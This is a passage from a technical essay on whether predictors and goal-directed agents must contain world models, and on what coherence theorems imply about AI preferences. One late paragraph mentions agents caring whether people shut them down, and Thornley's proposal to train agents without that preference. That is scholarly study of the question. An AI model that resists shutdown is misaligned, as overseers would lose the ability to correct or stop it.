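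Liu's example also doesn't match his theorem, which states that the best encoder gives more weight to the environment than to the system. In the example, the best encoder lies 43.7° from the system's axis, which gives the system a weight of 0.72 and the environment 0.69. Other examples satisfy the theorem, such as a quiet environment that doesn't interact with a noisy system. His network experiments found an average "causal fidelity" of 0.49, where 0.5 means equal sensitivity to the system and the environment. He asserts that the result extends to language models but doesn't test this. One experiment supports the modest conclusion that the choice of prediction target matters. Networks that predicted everything represented mainly the environment in 55% of tasks, compared with 24% for networks that predicted only the system.

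### Observing an action and choosing it

A model that perfectly predicts recorded actions and results may still be unable to predict what would happen if it chose an action itself, because a hidden cause can influence both the recorded actions and their results.

Suppose engineers keep a log of how they tried to fix each bug and whether it worked. Half the bugs are simple and half are complex. The engineers can tell which is which, but they don't write it down.

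| | Simple bug | Complex bug |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose a quick patch | 90% | 10% |
| Engineers choose a rewrite | 10% | 90% |
| A quick patch works | 90% | 20% |
| A rewrite works | 95% | 50% |

Quick patches worked more often than rewrites in the log, even though a rewrite is more likely to work on both kinds of bug. Of the bugs that received a quick patch, 90% were simple, so quick patches worked 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time. Only 10% of the bugs that received a rewrite were simple, so rewrites worked 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5% of the time. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must forecast exactly these rates. But always choosing a quick patch, whatever the bug, would work 55% of the time, and always choosing a rewrite would work 72.5% of the time.

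Statisticians write the first kind of probability as $P(Y \mid H, A)$, where $Y$ is the result, $H$ the history and $A$ the action. They write the second as $P(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(A))$, where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside. A belief state for the log contains the information needed for the first. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that computational mechanics also has a version of the belief state for systems that receive inputs. However, passive records don't always determine how such a system responds to them.

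The problem matters in practice when a model writes the log itself and someone carries out its choices. After it writes "quick patch", the model treats those words as evidence that an engineer saw a simple bug. It assigns a 90% probability to the bug being simple, although only half of bugs are, and predicts a success rate of 83% instead of 55%. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this mistake a delusion: an agent treats its own actions as evidence about its task. Asking the model for a successful outcome doesn't solve the problem. If a log entry begins by stating that the fix worked, the best prediction assigns a 60% probability to the engineer having chosen a quick patch, although a rewrite is the better choice.

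More entries from the same log wouldn't help, because a second company could have a log with exactly the same statistics even though quick patches really are the better choice there. At that company, all bugs are alike and engineers choose each method half the time, with quick patches working 83% of the time and rewrites 54.5%. Anyone who learns only from the logs must follow the same policy at both companies, and will fall at least 11 percentage points short of the best success rate at one of them. Yu (2026) proves a result of this kind in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. In a family of two-action environments, every method that learns only from observation does worse than the best policy in at least one environment, while a single informative intervention makes it possible to match the best policy in all of them.

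Yu also sets out conditions under which the two kinds of probability agree. The main ones are that no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the result, and that every action occurs in the data in each situation. If the engineers wrote "simple" or "complex" before choosing, a predictor would learn the right success rates for each kind of bug. Ortega and colleagues likewise find that the delusion disappears without hidden confounders, and that many practical domains may not suffer much from it. Real text also includes reports of randomized experiments, and predicting those well can require knowing what actions cause. Pretraining can therefore teach a model about the effects of actions, but whether it does depends on the text, and low loss alone isn't enough to show that it has.

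Training on outcome reward supplies the missing evidence, because the agent's own choices are interventions. If an agent can't tell which kind of bug it faces, its quick patches will work 55% of the time and its rewrites 72.5% of the time, so training will favour rewrites. The agent gets this evidence only for actions it tries, and a single task may require it to learn only which action is better, not what each one leads to.

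## What success at many goals requires

An agent that has to succeed at many different goals in the same environment needs to know how likely its actions are to have particular effects. Richens and colleagues prove this for a class of simple environments, and their theorem limits how inaccurate such an agent's knowledge can be.

### The theorem and its proof

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. It is also "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

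The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

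The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far as input and outputs an action, without any randomness. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If $n$ is greater than 1, an observer can then use the policy to calculate an estimate of each transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

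$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a coding agent's build passes 70% of the time, and we want to learn this number from the agent's choices. We ask the agent to open either the editor or the terminal as its first action, then run the build ten times. It succeeds if it opened the editor and at most $k$ runs pass, or if it opened the terminal and more than $k$ runs pass. The agent can't influence the build, so it does best by picking the more probable side, and its first action shows which side it picked.

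| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ passes | Chance of more than $k$ passes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Terminal |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Terminal |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Editor |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Editor |

An optimal agent switches to the editor at $k = 7$, the median number of passes. We can infer from this switch alone that the build's chance of passing is between about 0.645 and 0.742. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so we can infer less from its choices.

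More attempts give a more precise estimate of the probability. If the agent is optimal, the theorem bounds the error at 0.145 for ten attempts, which make a goal of depth 21, and at 0.014 for 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the error is at most 0.046 even if the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate.

Rare transitions are an exception. If the build passes only 1% of the time, ten attempts will probably produce no passes, so an optimal agent opens the editor for every $k$, just as it would if the build could never pass. Distinguishing the two cases requires goals with at least 69 attempts.

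The theorem shows that an observer can compute a world model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the mean error of these estimates for some of the conditions:

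| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still worked when average regret was low. However, the agents already had explicit world models, which they used to plan. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can extract a model an agent already has, but not that training creates a model in an agent built without one. The errors fit this reading, since after 500 training steps, when an agent's own model is poor, asking about deeper goals hardly reduces them. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

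### Goals that end after one step

The bound is uninformative for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, so Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about them. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "the next state must be one of these", its policy is consistent with any single transition probability having any value from 0 to 1. The agent therefore need not contain a world model.

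The proof relies on ties between actions. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so a given policy is compatible with any transition probabilities. An observer can still learn how actions rank. For example, if the coding agent patches instead of rewriting when its goal is to fix the bug at the next step, a patch is at least as likely to work as a rewrite, but their probabilities of success could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.3 and 0.3.

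### Average regret and random choices

Low regret on every goal is a demanding premise, and language models usually choose at random to some extent. Nayebi relaxes both requirements, using only the average regret over a set of either-or goals. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, the other side wins with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, and the agent picks the worse side with probability $w$. Its normalized regret is then

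$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the better side wins 75% of the time, a regret of 3% means the agent picks the worse side 4.5% of the time. When the two sides are nearly equal, regret barely constrains the choice, but with many attempts only a small share of the thresholds $k$ give bets this close. Under Nayebi's bound, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most about $1.73/\sqrt{n} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$ for $n$ attempts and an average regret of $\bar\delta$ (counting bets with $m$ below 0.25 as close). For 10,000 attempts and a regret of 1%, this limit is 0.032.

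A low average error can mean very little in a large environment. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each action in each state always leads to one particular state. The average covers every conceivable transition, and 999 out of every 1,000 never happen. Consider a policy that always bets on "at most $k$" and then acts at random until it has made the required attempts. This bet is correct for every transition that never happens, so the policy's average regret is below 0.1%, even though it contains no information about this environment. The theorem still holds, because the recovered model, which gives every transition probability zero, also has an average error of only 0.001. Evaluators should therefore check how well such a policy would do before inferring a world model from low average regret.

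*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the requirement of low regret on every goal but allows random policies. The theorem then requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses between the two sides by tossing a fair coin succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The earlier result about an agent with only 10% of the best success rate therefore depends on the agent being deterministic.

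Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between aiming for a run of passes and aiming for a run of failures. With a build that passes 70% of the time, three passes in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four passes in a row (0.240) are less likely. An optimal agent therefore chooses three passes over one failure, but one failure over four passes. These two choices show that the chance of a pass is between 0.682 and 0.725, a narrower range than the ten-attempt goals give.

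### Hidden states

The theorem extends to environments that the agent only partly observes, but this depends on how we state the goals. Cifuentes states them in terms of the hidden states, and the result then holds even if the agent observes nothing, because only its first choice requires knowledge. After that, it can wander at random until it has made all the attempts. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Training could reward such goals only if the grader has access to the hidden state, as a simulator does. If the goals refer to observations and all states look alike, an optimal agent need not know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, since wandering would no longer be optimal.

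Nayebi uses observations and recovers predictions of them instead of hidden transitions. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them, such as the word "passed" appearing in the output after three particular commands. The agent bets for or against the event, then the actions go ahead regardless of its bet.

Ordinary bets don't reveal probabilities. If a hidden condition holds with probability 0.7 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the best bets can be identical for every test. To recover the probability, Nayebi replaces the bet against the event with a lottery that pays off with a known probability $\lambda$. The point at which an optimal agent switches reveals the event's probability, as in the earlier choice between a patch and a lottery. If the agent faces $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and has an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared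 error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten values and a regret of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. With no regret it is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember differences between histories that affect how it should bet. Suppose a build will pass with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the agent's memory is the same in both cases. It must then bet the same way in both. If it always bets on a pass, its regret is zero in the first case and 89% in the second, for an average of 44%, and no other way of betting does better. Wentworth's repaired good regulator theorem requires exact optimality and a penalty on memory, while Nayebi's result requires neither. But we learn little from either about a transformer whose whole history fits in its context window.

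### Changes to the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment instead of the goal. The agent observes some variables and makes one decision, which affects its score but not the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent still decides optimally after every intervention of a certain kind, then, except in finely tuned environments, an observer can work out the causal relations among all the variables that influence its score, including hidden ones. If the agent has a small regret, the observer's errors grow in proportion to that regret.

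For example, suppose server outages and alerts each occur half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. When an alert sounds, a forecaster can bet that there is an outage, which earns 1 point if correct, or decline and receive 0.7 points for certain. Normally the bet is better because it earns 0.9 points on average. Now suppose someone sets off the alert by hand and tells the forecaster. If outages cause alerts, the chance of an outage is only 50%, and the forecaster should decline. If alerts cause outages, perhaps because an alert shuts down the server, the chance is still 90%, and the forecaster should bet. The original data fit both explanations equally well, so a forecaster that chooses correctly when the alert is set off by hand must have information about which is true.

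Success at many goals requires less causal knowledge than this. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally with the transition function alone, which generally doesn't determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Nayebi notes that it also doesn't determine what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion. For example, if patches and rewrites each fix half of all bugs, they might fix the same half or opposite halves, so these rates don't determine whether a rewrite would have fixed a bug that a patch didn't.

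Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that decisions don't affect the environment. Next-token prediction meets this assumption, because a forecast doesn't change the text, but low loss on the training data doesn't imply success after every intervention. In the outage example, both causal explanations allow the same lowest possible loss. Most agents trained on outcome reward don't meet the assumption, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result could be extended, but training in simulators with varied physics comes closer to testing an agent on many interventions. They also caution that a simple reward signal may not be enough to produce a causal model, because the training data might not contain the information needed to learn one.

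### Does outcome reward supply enough goals?

An agent can maximize a single fixed reward without learning what most of its actions do. For example, suppose a delivery robot travels a one-way loop of 1,000 numbered rooms and earns a reward of 1 for each lap. Every room has a "forward" button that leads to the next room and nine other buttons that either send the robot back to a lower-numbered room or leave it where it is. The best policy is to press "forward" every time. This policy has no regret, but it carries no information about where the other 9,000 buttons lead.

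Varying the goal doesn't necessarily help. If the robot is told to reach a particular room eventually, it can keep pressing "forward" until it gets there, whichever room it is. It needs to recognize the room but still doesn't need to know about the other buttons. That changes if it has a time limit. A robot in room 500 that has to reach room 400 quickly should look for a button that takes it back, since going forward takes 900 steps.

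Training a language model on varied instructions comes closer to meeting the premises of Richens and colleagues, because the instruction gives the policy a goal as input. Several premises still fail. A coding agent sees only part of its environment and can take irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Training raises average reward on the instructions developers chose, so the agent may do badly on others. Hardly any of those instructions require the agent to choose between getting more than seven passing builds and getting at most seven.

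But ordinary instructions can force similar choices. The earlier agent can't tell simple bugs from complex ones, so its quick patches work 55% of the time and its rewrites 72.5%. Different users might subtract different amounts from the reward for the extra time a rewrite takes. The agent should rewrite when this penalty is below 0.175 and patch when it is above, so the point where it switches reveals the difference between the two success rates, but not either rate. If the agent can also hand the task to a colleague for a guaranteed reward, and the size of that reward varies, its choices reveal the rates too.

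So an agent with low regret across such instructions must have fairly accurate information about the consequences that affect its choices. It may know nothing about other consequences, and a high benchmark score on tasks that don't depend on them is not evidence that it knows about them.

### Prediction loss as a set of bets

Pretraining lacks the range of goals that Richens and colleagues require, but it meets Nayebi's threshold-bet premise for tests that involve no actions. The following derivation is not in Nayebi's paper, which mentions proper scoring rules only as related work.

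Take an event with true probability $p$ and a forecast $q$. At each threshold $c$, someone uses the forecast to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery that pays off with probability $c$. They bet on the event if $q > c$ and take the lottery otherwise. This is a mistake only when $c$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and it then lowers the chance of winning by $|p - c|$. Now add up these losses over all thresholds, with weight $1/(c(1-c))$. If $q$ is below $p$, the total is

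$$\int_q^p \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = \int_q^p \left(\frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}\right)dc = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the forecast's excess loss. The same formula holds if $q$ is above $p$. Prediction loss is therefore a weighted sum of losses on bets at every threshold, plus the event's entropy.

For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and a forecast of 0.5, the formula on the right gives $0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3\ln 0.6 \approx 0.082$ nats (the same 0.119 bits as before). To check this against the bets, divide the thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 into four equal intervals and use the middle of each:

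| Threshold $c$ | Lost chance of winning | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.175 | 4.01 | 0.702 |
| 0.575 | 0.125 | 4.09 | 0.512 |
| 0.625 | 0.075 | 4.27 | 0.320 |
| 0.675 | 0.025 | 4.56 | 0.114 |

The products add up to 1.647. Multiplying by the width of each interval, 0.05, gives 0.082 again.

Nayebi's premise concerns normalized regret, which is the lost chance of winning divided by the best available chance. The best available chance is at least $c$, because the lottery is always an option, so normalized regret is at most the weighted loss. The average normalized regret over all thresholds is therefore at most the excess loss in nats. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats has an average normalized regret of at most 1%.

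For the next token, this adds little, since the forecast is already the probability we would infer from the bets. It's more informative about events that take many tokens to unfold, such as whether a court judgment will end in a conviction. The expected excess loss on a passage is the sum of the expected excess losses on its tokens, and the excess loss on any event in the passage can't exceed that sum. If a model's excess loss is 0.001 nats per token and the next 100 tokens settle the question, the excess loss on the event is at most 0.1 nats. The probability of conviction implied by the model's forecasts is then wrong by at most 0.22 on average. The guarantee weakens as the event gets further away, and applying it to real text would require knowing the text's entropy.

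The premise fails for tests that depend on the model's own actions, because prediction loss scores the model on what followed other people's recorded actions. In the earlier log of bug fixes, where a hidden cause influenced the recorded actions, the best forecast is that a quick patch has an 83% chance of working, but a patch chosen without knowing the type of bug works 55% of the time. Someone who used that forecast to bet on such patches would bet wrongly at every threshold between 0.55 and 0.83. Their average normalized regret would be about 5%, even though the predictor's excess loss is zero.

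### One-step predictors and one-step agents

The second theorem of Richens and colleagues is about agents that choose actions, whereas a predictor reports probabilities. So the theorem doesn't show that predictors need no world model, even though pretraining is myopic. An agent that chooses a patch over a rewrite reveals only which is more likely to work, but a predictor with the lowest possible loss must output each option's actual chance of success, at least in situations the data cover.

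The number of steps therefore doesn't matter here. Nayebi's threshold bets also involve just one choice, but they reveal probabilities because the lottery gives the agent a known probability to compare with. The first theorem of Richens and colleagues has no lottery, and repeated attempts provide the comparison instead.

If a text records each state, action and next state in full, and the actions were chosen at random, a perfect predictor's forecasts of the next state are exactly the transition probabilities. These forecasts are a world model as Richens and colleagues define it, even though the predictor has no goals. This holds only for transitions that occur in the data, and Detkov and Thomson found that networks can fail on the rest.

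Game transcripts come close to this ideal because the moves fully determine the board. Richens and Everitt discuss a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers could read the board state from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in training. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce an internal model that a network uses. Most text records people's situations and actions far less completely than an Othello transcript records a game.

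## Coherence theorems: consistent beliefs and consistent preferences

Coherence theorems connect inconsistency with avoidable losses. Theorems about beliefs show that if a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another, some other forecast scores better whatever happens. Theorems about preferences show that an agent with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up with what it started with. The two kinds of theorem have different premises, and each training objective meets only some of them. People nonetheless often cite both together to argue that any capable system must maximize expected utility.

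### Forecasts that lose whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The log score penalizes each forecast $x$ by $-\log_2 x$ bits if its event happens and $-\log_2(1-x)$ bits if it doesn't, and the forecaster's total penalty is the sum for the two forecasts.

| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Total loss if it rains | Total loss if it stays dry |
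|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.059 bits | 2.059 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.304 bits | 6.644 bits |

The forecaster could have reduced its loss by 0.059 bits by switching to 0.5 and 0.5, without knowing anything about the weather. A forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 may turn out to be terrible, but it can't be improved in this way, because any alternative does worse in at least one kind of weather.

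Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this always happens when a continuous, strictly proper score is added up over a finite list of events. If the forecasts could all come from one probability distribution, no other forecasts do at least as well in every possible case. If they couldn't, some consistent set of forecasts does strictly better in every case. Bruno de Finetti had earlier proved this for squared error. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

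The proof is easiest to see with squared error. The two forecasts are the coordinates of a point. Consistent forecasts lie on the line from (1, 0), the outcome if it rains, to (0, 1), the outcome if it doesn't. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end of the line from 0.52 to 0.50. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure of separation that satisfies a similar inequality.

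### Why a language model's probabilities add up

Prediction loss doesn't penalize inconsistency in the same way, because it uses the log score, which depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and a network could output any number from 0 to 1 for each. Inconsistent outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 would give a loss of 0.737 bits whichever token came next, while consistent outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit. A network that output 1 for every token would have a loss of zero.

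Language models can't exploit this because their last step, called a softmax, rescales the outputs to add up to 1. The consistency therefore comes from the architecture. Given that constraint, the log score rewards accurate probabilities. The probabilities of whole strings are consistent too. For instance, the probability that a text begins with "good" equals the sum of the probabilities that it begins with "good" followed by each possible next token.

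But these are probabilities of strings, and a string's probability differs from the probability that its claim is true. Suppose we ask a model "Is the bug in the parser?" and, separately, "Is the bug outside the parser?", and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times. This breaks no law of probability, because each number is the probability of a word after a different text. A perfect predictor might even have to do this, because if people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, "yes" could be the more common answer to both.

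Training on outcome reward can come closer to the theorem's premises. If developers ask a model for probabilities, phrase each question both ways and reward it with a proper scoring rule, the average reward adds up the two penalties as the theorem requires. If they instead give a reward of 1 for each correct yes-or-no answer, a model that says "yes" to both questions about the parser always gets exactly one right. A model that answers consistently gets both right or both wrong, so neither model does better in every case. The consistent model earns more on average only if it does better than chance on the question.

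### Contradictions about facts

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured such contradictions in seven open-weight models. For every pair of 50 US cities, they asked which has the larger population, and they compared the half-lives of 50 isotopes in the same way. They asked each question in four wordings, with the options in both orders. Since each set has one true ranking, a model that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A must be wrong at least once.

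Random slips can also produce such cycles, so the researchers tested for a pattern that slips alone wouldn't explain. Suppose a model has one ranking and adds the same kind of noise to every item. If it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is larger than either of the others. The models violated this rule more often than a single noisy ranking could explain. The violations remained statistically significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. Statistical significance doesn't measure how common the contradictions are, though, since small deviations become detectable with enough questions.

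Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C for 60% of its answers and C, A, B for the rest. It then always picks A over B but picks A over C only 60% of the time, which breaks the rule. For city populations, they estimated that both Gemma models effectively used 1.0 rankings, DeepSeek-R1 14B about 3 and OLMo 3 7B 4.9. Their method becomes unreliable at around five rankings, so the OLMo figure is uncertain. For half-lives, the estimate for OLMo was only one ranking, so the number isn't a fixed property of a model.

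We would expect this from training on text by many people who disagree. But the study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which stage of training produces the contradictions.

### Consistent preferences and money pumps

The best-known theorem about preferences is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are outcomes with known probabilities, and assumes four axioms:

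| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both cases |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |

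An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of $u$. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

To see how the utilities arise, suppose a coding agent's best outcome is a fixed bug, with utility 1, and its worst is a broken build, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between leaving the bug alone and a gamble with a 30% chance of a fix and a 70% chance of a broken build, then leaving the bug alone has utility 0.3. Now consider a patch with a 50% chance of fixing the bug, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of breaking the build. Independence lets us replace "changing nothing" with the equivalent gamble, so the patch's expected utility is its total chance of a fix, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59. This is higher than 0.3, so the agent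 should try the patch rather than leave the bug alone.

The usual argument for these axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose an agent prefers server A to server B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with C, then pays $1 to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has the server it started with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

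Two later theorems do not take probabilities as given. In the 1950s, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between actions with uncertain results. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem assumes a score for each action in each possible situation. Roughly, a strategy maximizes the expected score for some set of probabilities over situations if no alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

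For example, suppose a bug is either in the parser or in the database code. Patching the right module earns 1, patching the wrong one earns 0, and an audit earns 0.4 either way. Tossing a coin to choose a module earns 0.5 on average wherever the bug is, so the audit is a mistake. No belief justifies the audit, because under any belief at least one module has a 50% or greater chance of containing the bug. If the audit earned 0.75, no strategy would beat it in both cases, and it would be the best choice for anyone who gave the parser a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

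### What reward maximization implies

Prediction loss ranks forecasts by their accuracy, whether the text describes a fixed bug or a broken build, so it does not define preferences over outcomes in the world. A perfect predictor of one person's choices would reproduce that person's preferences, whether or not they are consistent.

Part of the theorems' conclusion is true by definition for a policy that maximizes expected outcome reward, because the policy behaves as if the reward were its utility function. By Wald's theorem, if no alternative policy does better across a set of environments, the policy also maximizes average reward for some weighting of those environments. But the weights describe the policy's behaviour and need not match any beliefs the network has.

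Neither result shows that the network contains a utility function or predicts what it would do outside training. As Turner argues, reward can shape a network without becoming its goal. Training also puts little pressure on rare inconsistencies. If an agent loses $3 to a money pump in one episode out of 1,000, its average loss is 0.3 cents per episode.

Even an optimal policy can keep cyclic preferences if developers penalize it for drifting from the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, and all three earn the same reward. The optimal policy keeps these probabilities, since any change would incur the penalty without increasing the reward.

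Suppose A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a penalty weight of 1. In each choice, the best policy adds the difference in reward to the pretrained model's log odds. It picks A over B and B over C 71% of the time, and A over C 64% of the time. These preferences no longer form a cycle, but they still break the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, because the preference is weakest between A and C, where the difference in reward is largest. So this kind of inconsistency doesn't show that a model is a poor maximizer of the objective that developers actually use.

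### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah argues that coherence theorems cannot show that an AI system pursues goals, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Given a policy $\pi$, define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This kind of utility function gives the policy the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function. So does the agent that paid $3 for its own server, if it values making those trades in that order. We can call its behaviour a mistake only if we assume it cares about which server and how much money it ends up with.

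To give the coherence theorems content, we need to assume there is some resource, such as money, that the agent would rather have than waste. Requiring utility to depend only on the final state isn't enough, because an agent that likes being poorer would be happy with the result of the money pump. The assumption about resources has to come from outside the theorems.

Critics reply that training supplies the missing premise. They argue that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize wasteful cycles, so training will remove agents with strange preferences over histories. This is a good reason to expect agents trained on outcome reward to avoid such cycles in situations like those in training. But critics who argue this way concede Shah's logical point, because their argument relies on how developers train the agent. The reply also doesn't apply to pretraining, which doesn't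 score later outcomes.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest version, in which selection for success creates pressure towards coherence because agents that waste what they value tend to do worse. The strength of this pressure depends on how often inconsistency makes an agent do worse. A coding agent that makes one patch per episode may never face the sequence of choices that would expose a cycle in its preferences.

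Another reply is that utility functions like $U$ are too complicated. A policy that did something arbitrary after every possible history would need an impossibly large table, so real systems must follow simpler rules. That rules out most arbitrary behaviour, but not a twitching robot, which also follows a simple rule. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

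### Agents that decline to compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step, the common claim that an agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one unless it maximizes expected utility. He argues that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't refer to such strategies, and arguments about inconsistent betting odds constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem does refer to such strategies, but it assumes a complete and transitive ranking of the results in each situation.

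Thornley doubts completeness more than any other premise. An agent may lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. We can tell which by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, they will take whichever pot we add $1 to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add $1 to the egg. This person's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

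A money pump can threaten such a person. If they own the egg, they might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They might then swap the album for the egg minus $1, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would have lost $1, but nothing in their preferences forces them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests they can prevent the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they previously turned down. Under this rule, they would refuse the egg minus $1 because they had already given up the egg. Thornley shows that someone who knows what offers are coming and plans ahead can always follow this rule without acting against any preference.

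Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays popularized coherence arguments in AI safety, replied that an agent with no preference between two goods shouldn't object to swapping them in whichever direction completes the pump, but the agent does object to losing the dollar. Others argued that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the existing theorems do connect coherence with avoiding losses. This objection is only about the definition and doesn't settle whether completeness is a requirement.

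An agent that follows Thornley's rule may still come to look as if it has complete preferences. Once it has turned down the egg for the album, its memory of that choice determines how it responds to many later offers. An observer who sees only those later responses could fit a utility function to them, even though the agent still can't compare the egg and the album.

Wentworth's work on subagents models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which any member can veto a change. For example, one member might care about how fast a program runs and another about how reliable it is. If version A is faster and version B is more reliable, the committee keeps whichever it already has, even if someone makes the other slightly better. No sequence of offers can make it accept a version that is worse for both members than the one it started with. It therefore avoids money pumps without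 maximizing any single utility function.

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such committees tend not to last, because their members can gain by making a deal. Suppose each proposed change is equally likely to give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, or the reverse. If each member can veto changes, none will pass. If both agree in advance to accept every such proposal, each gains an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point per proposal. The committee then acts like a single agent that maximizes the sum of the two scores. This argument requires members who can predict the proposals and keep their word, so it identifies another pressure towards completeness but doesn't prove that committees will reach it.

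Outcome reward assigns a number to each result it scores, so any two of those results can be compared. An exactly optimal policy therefore can't treat results with different rewards as incomparable. But a grader that only checks whether a program passes its tests gives a fast version and a reliable one the same reward if both pass, so the reward doesn't constrain how the policy chooses between them.

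That gap matters for safety because researchers often assume that a capable agent must care whether people shut it down. They reason that an agent with complete preferences usually ranks being shut down above or below continuing. Thornley hopes to train agents that lack such a preference. Since the argument for completeness fails, it doesn't rule out this proposal, but its failure doesn't show that the proposal would work.

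### Utility functions fitted to language models

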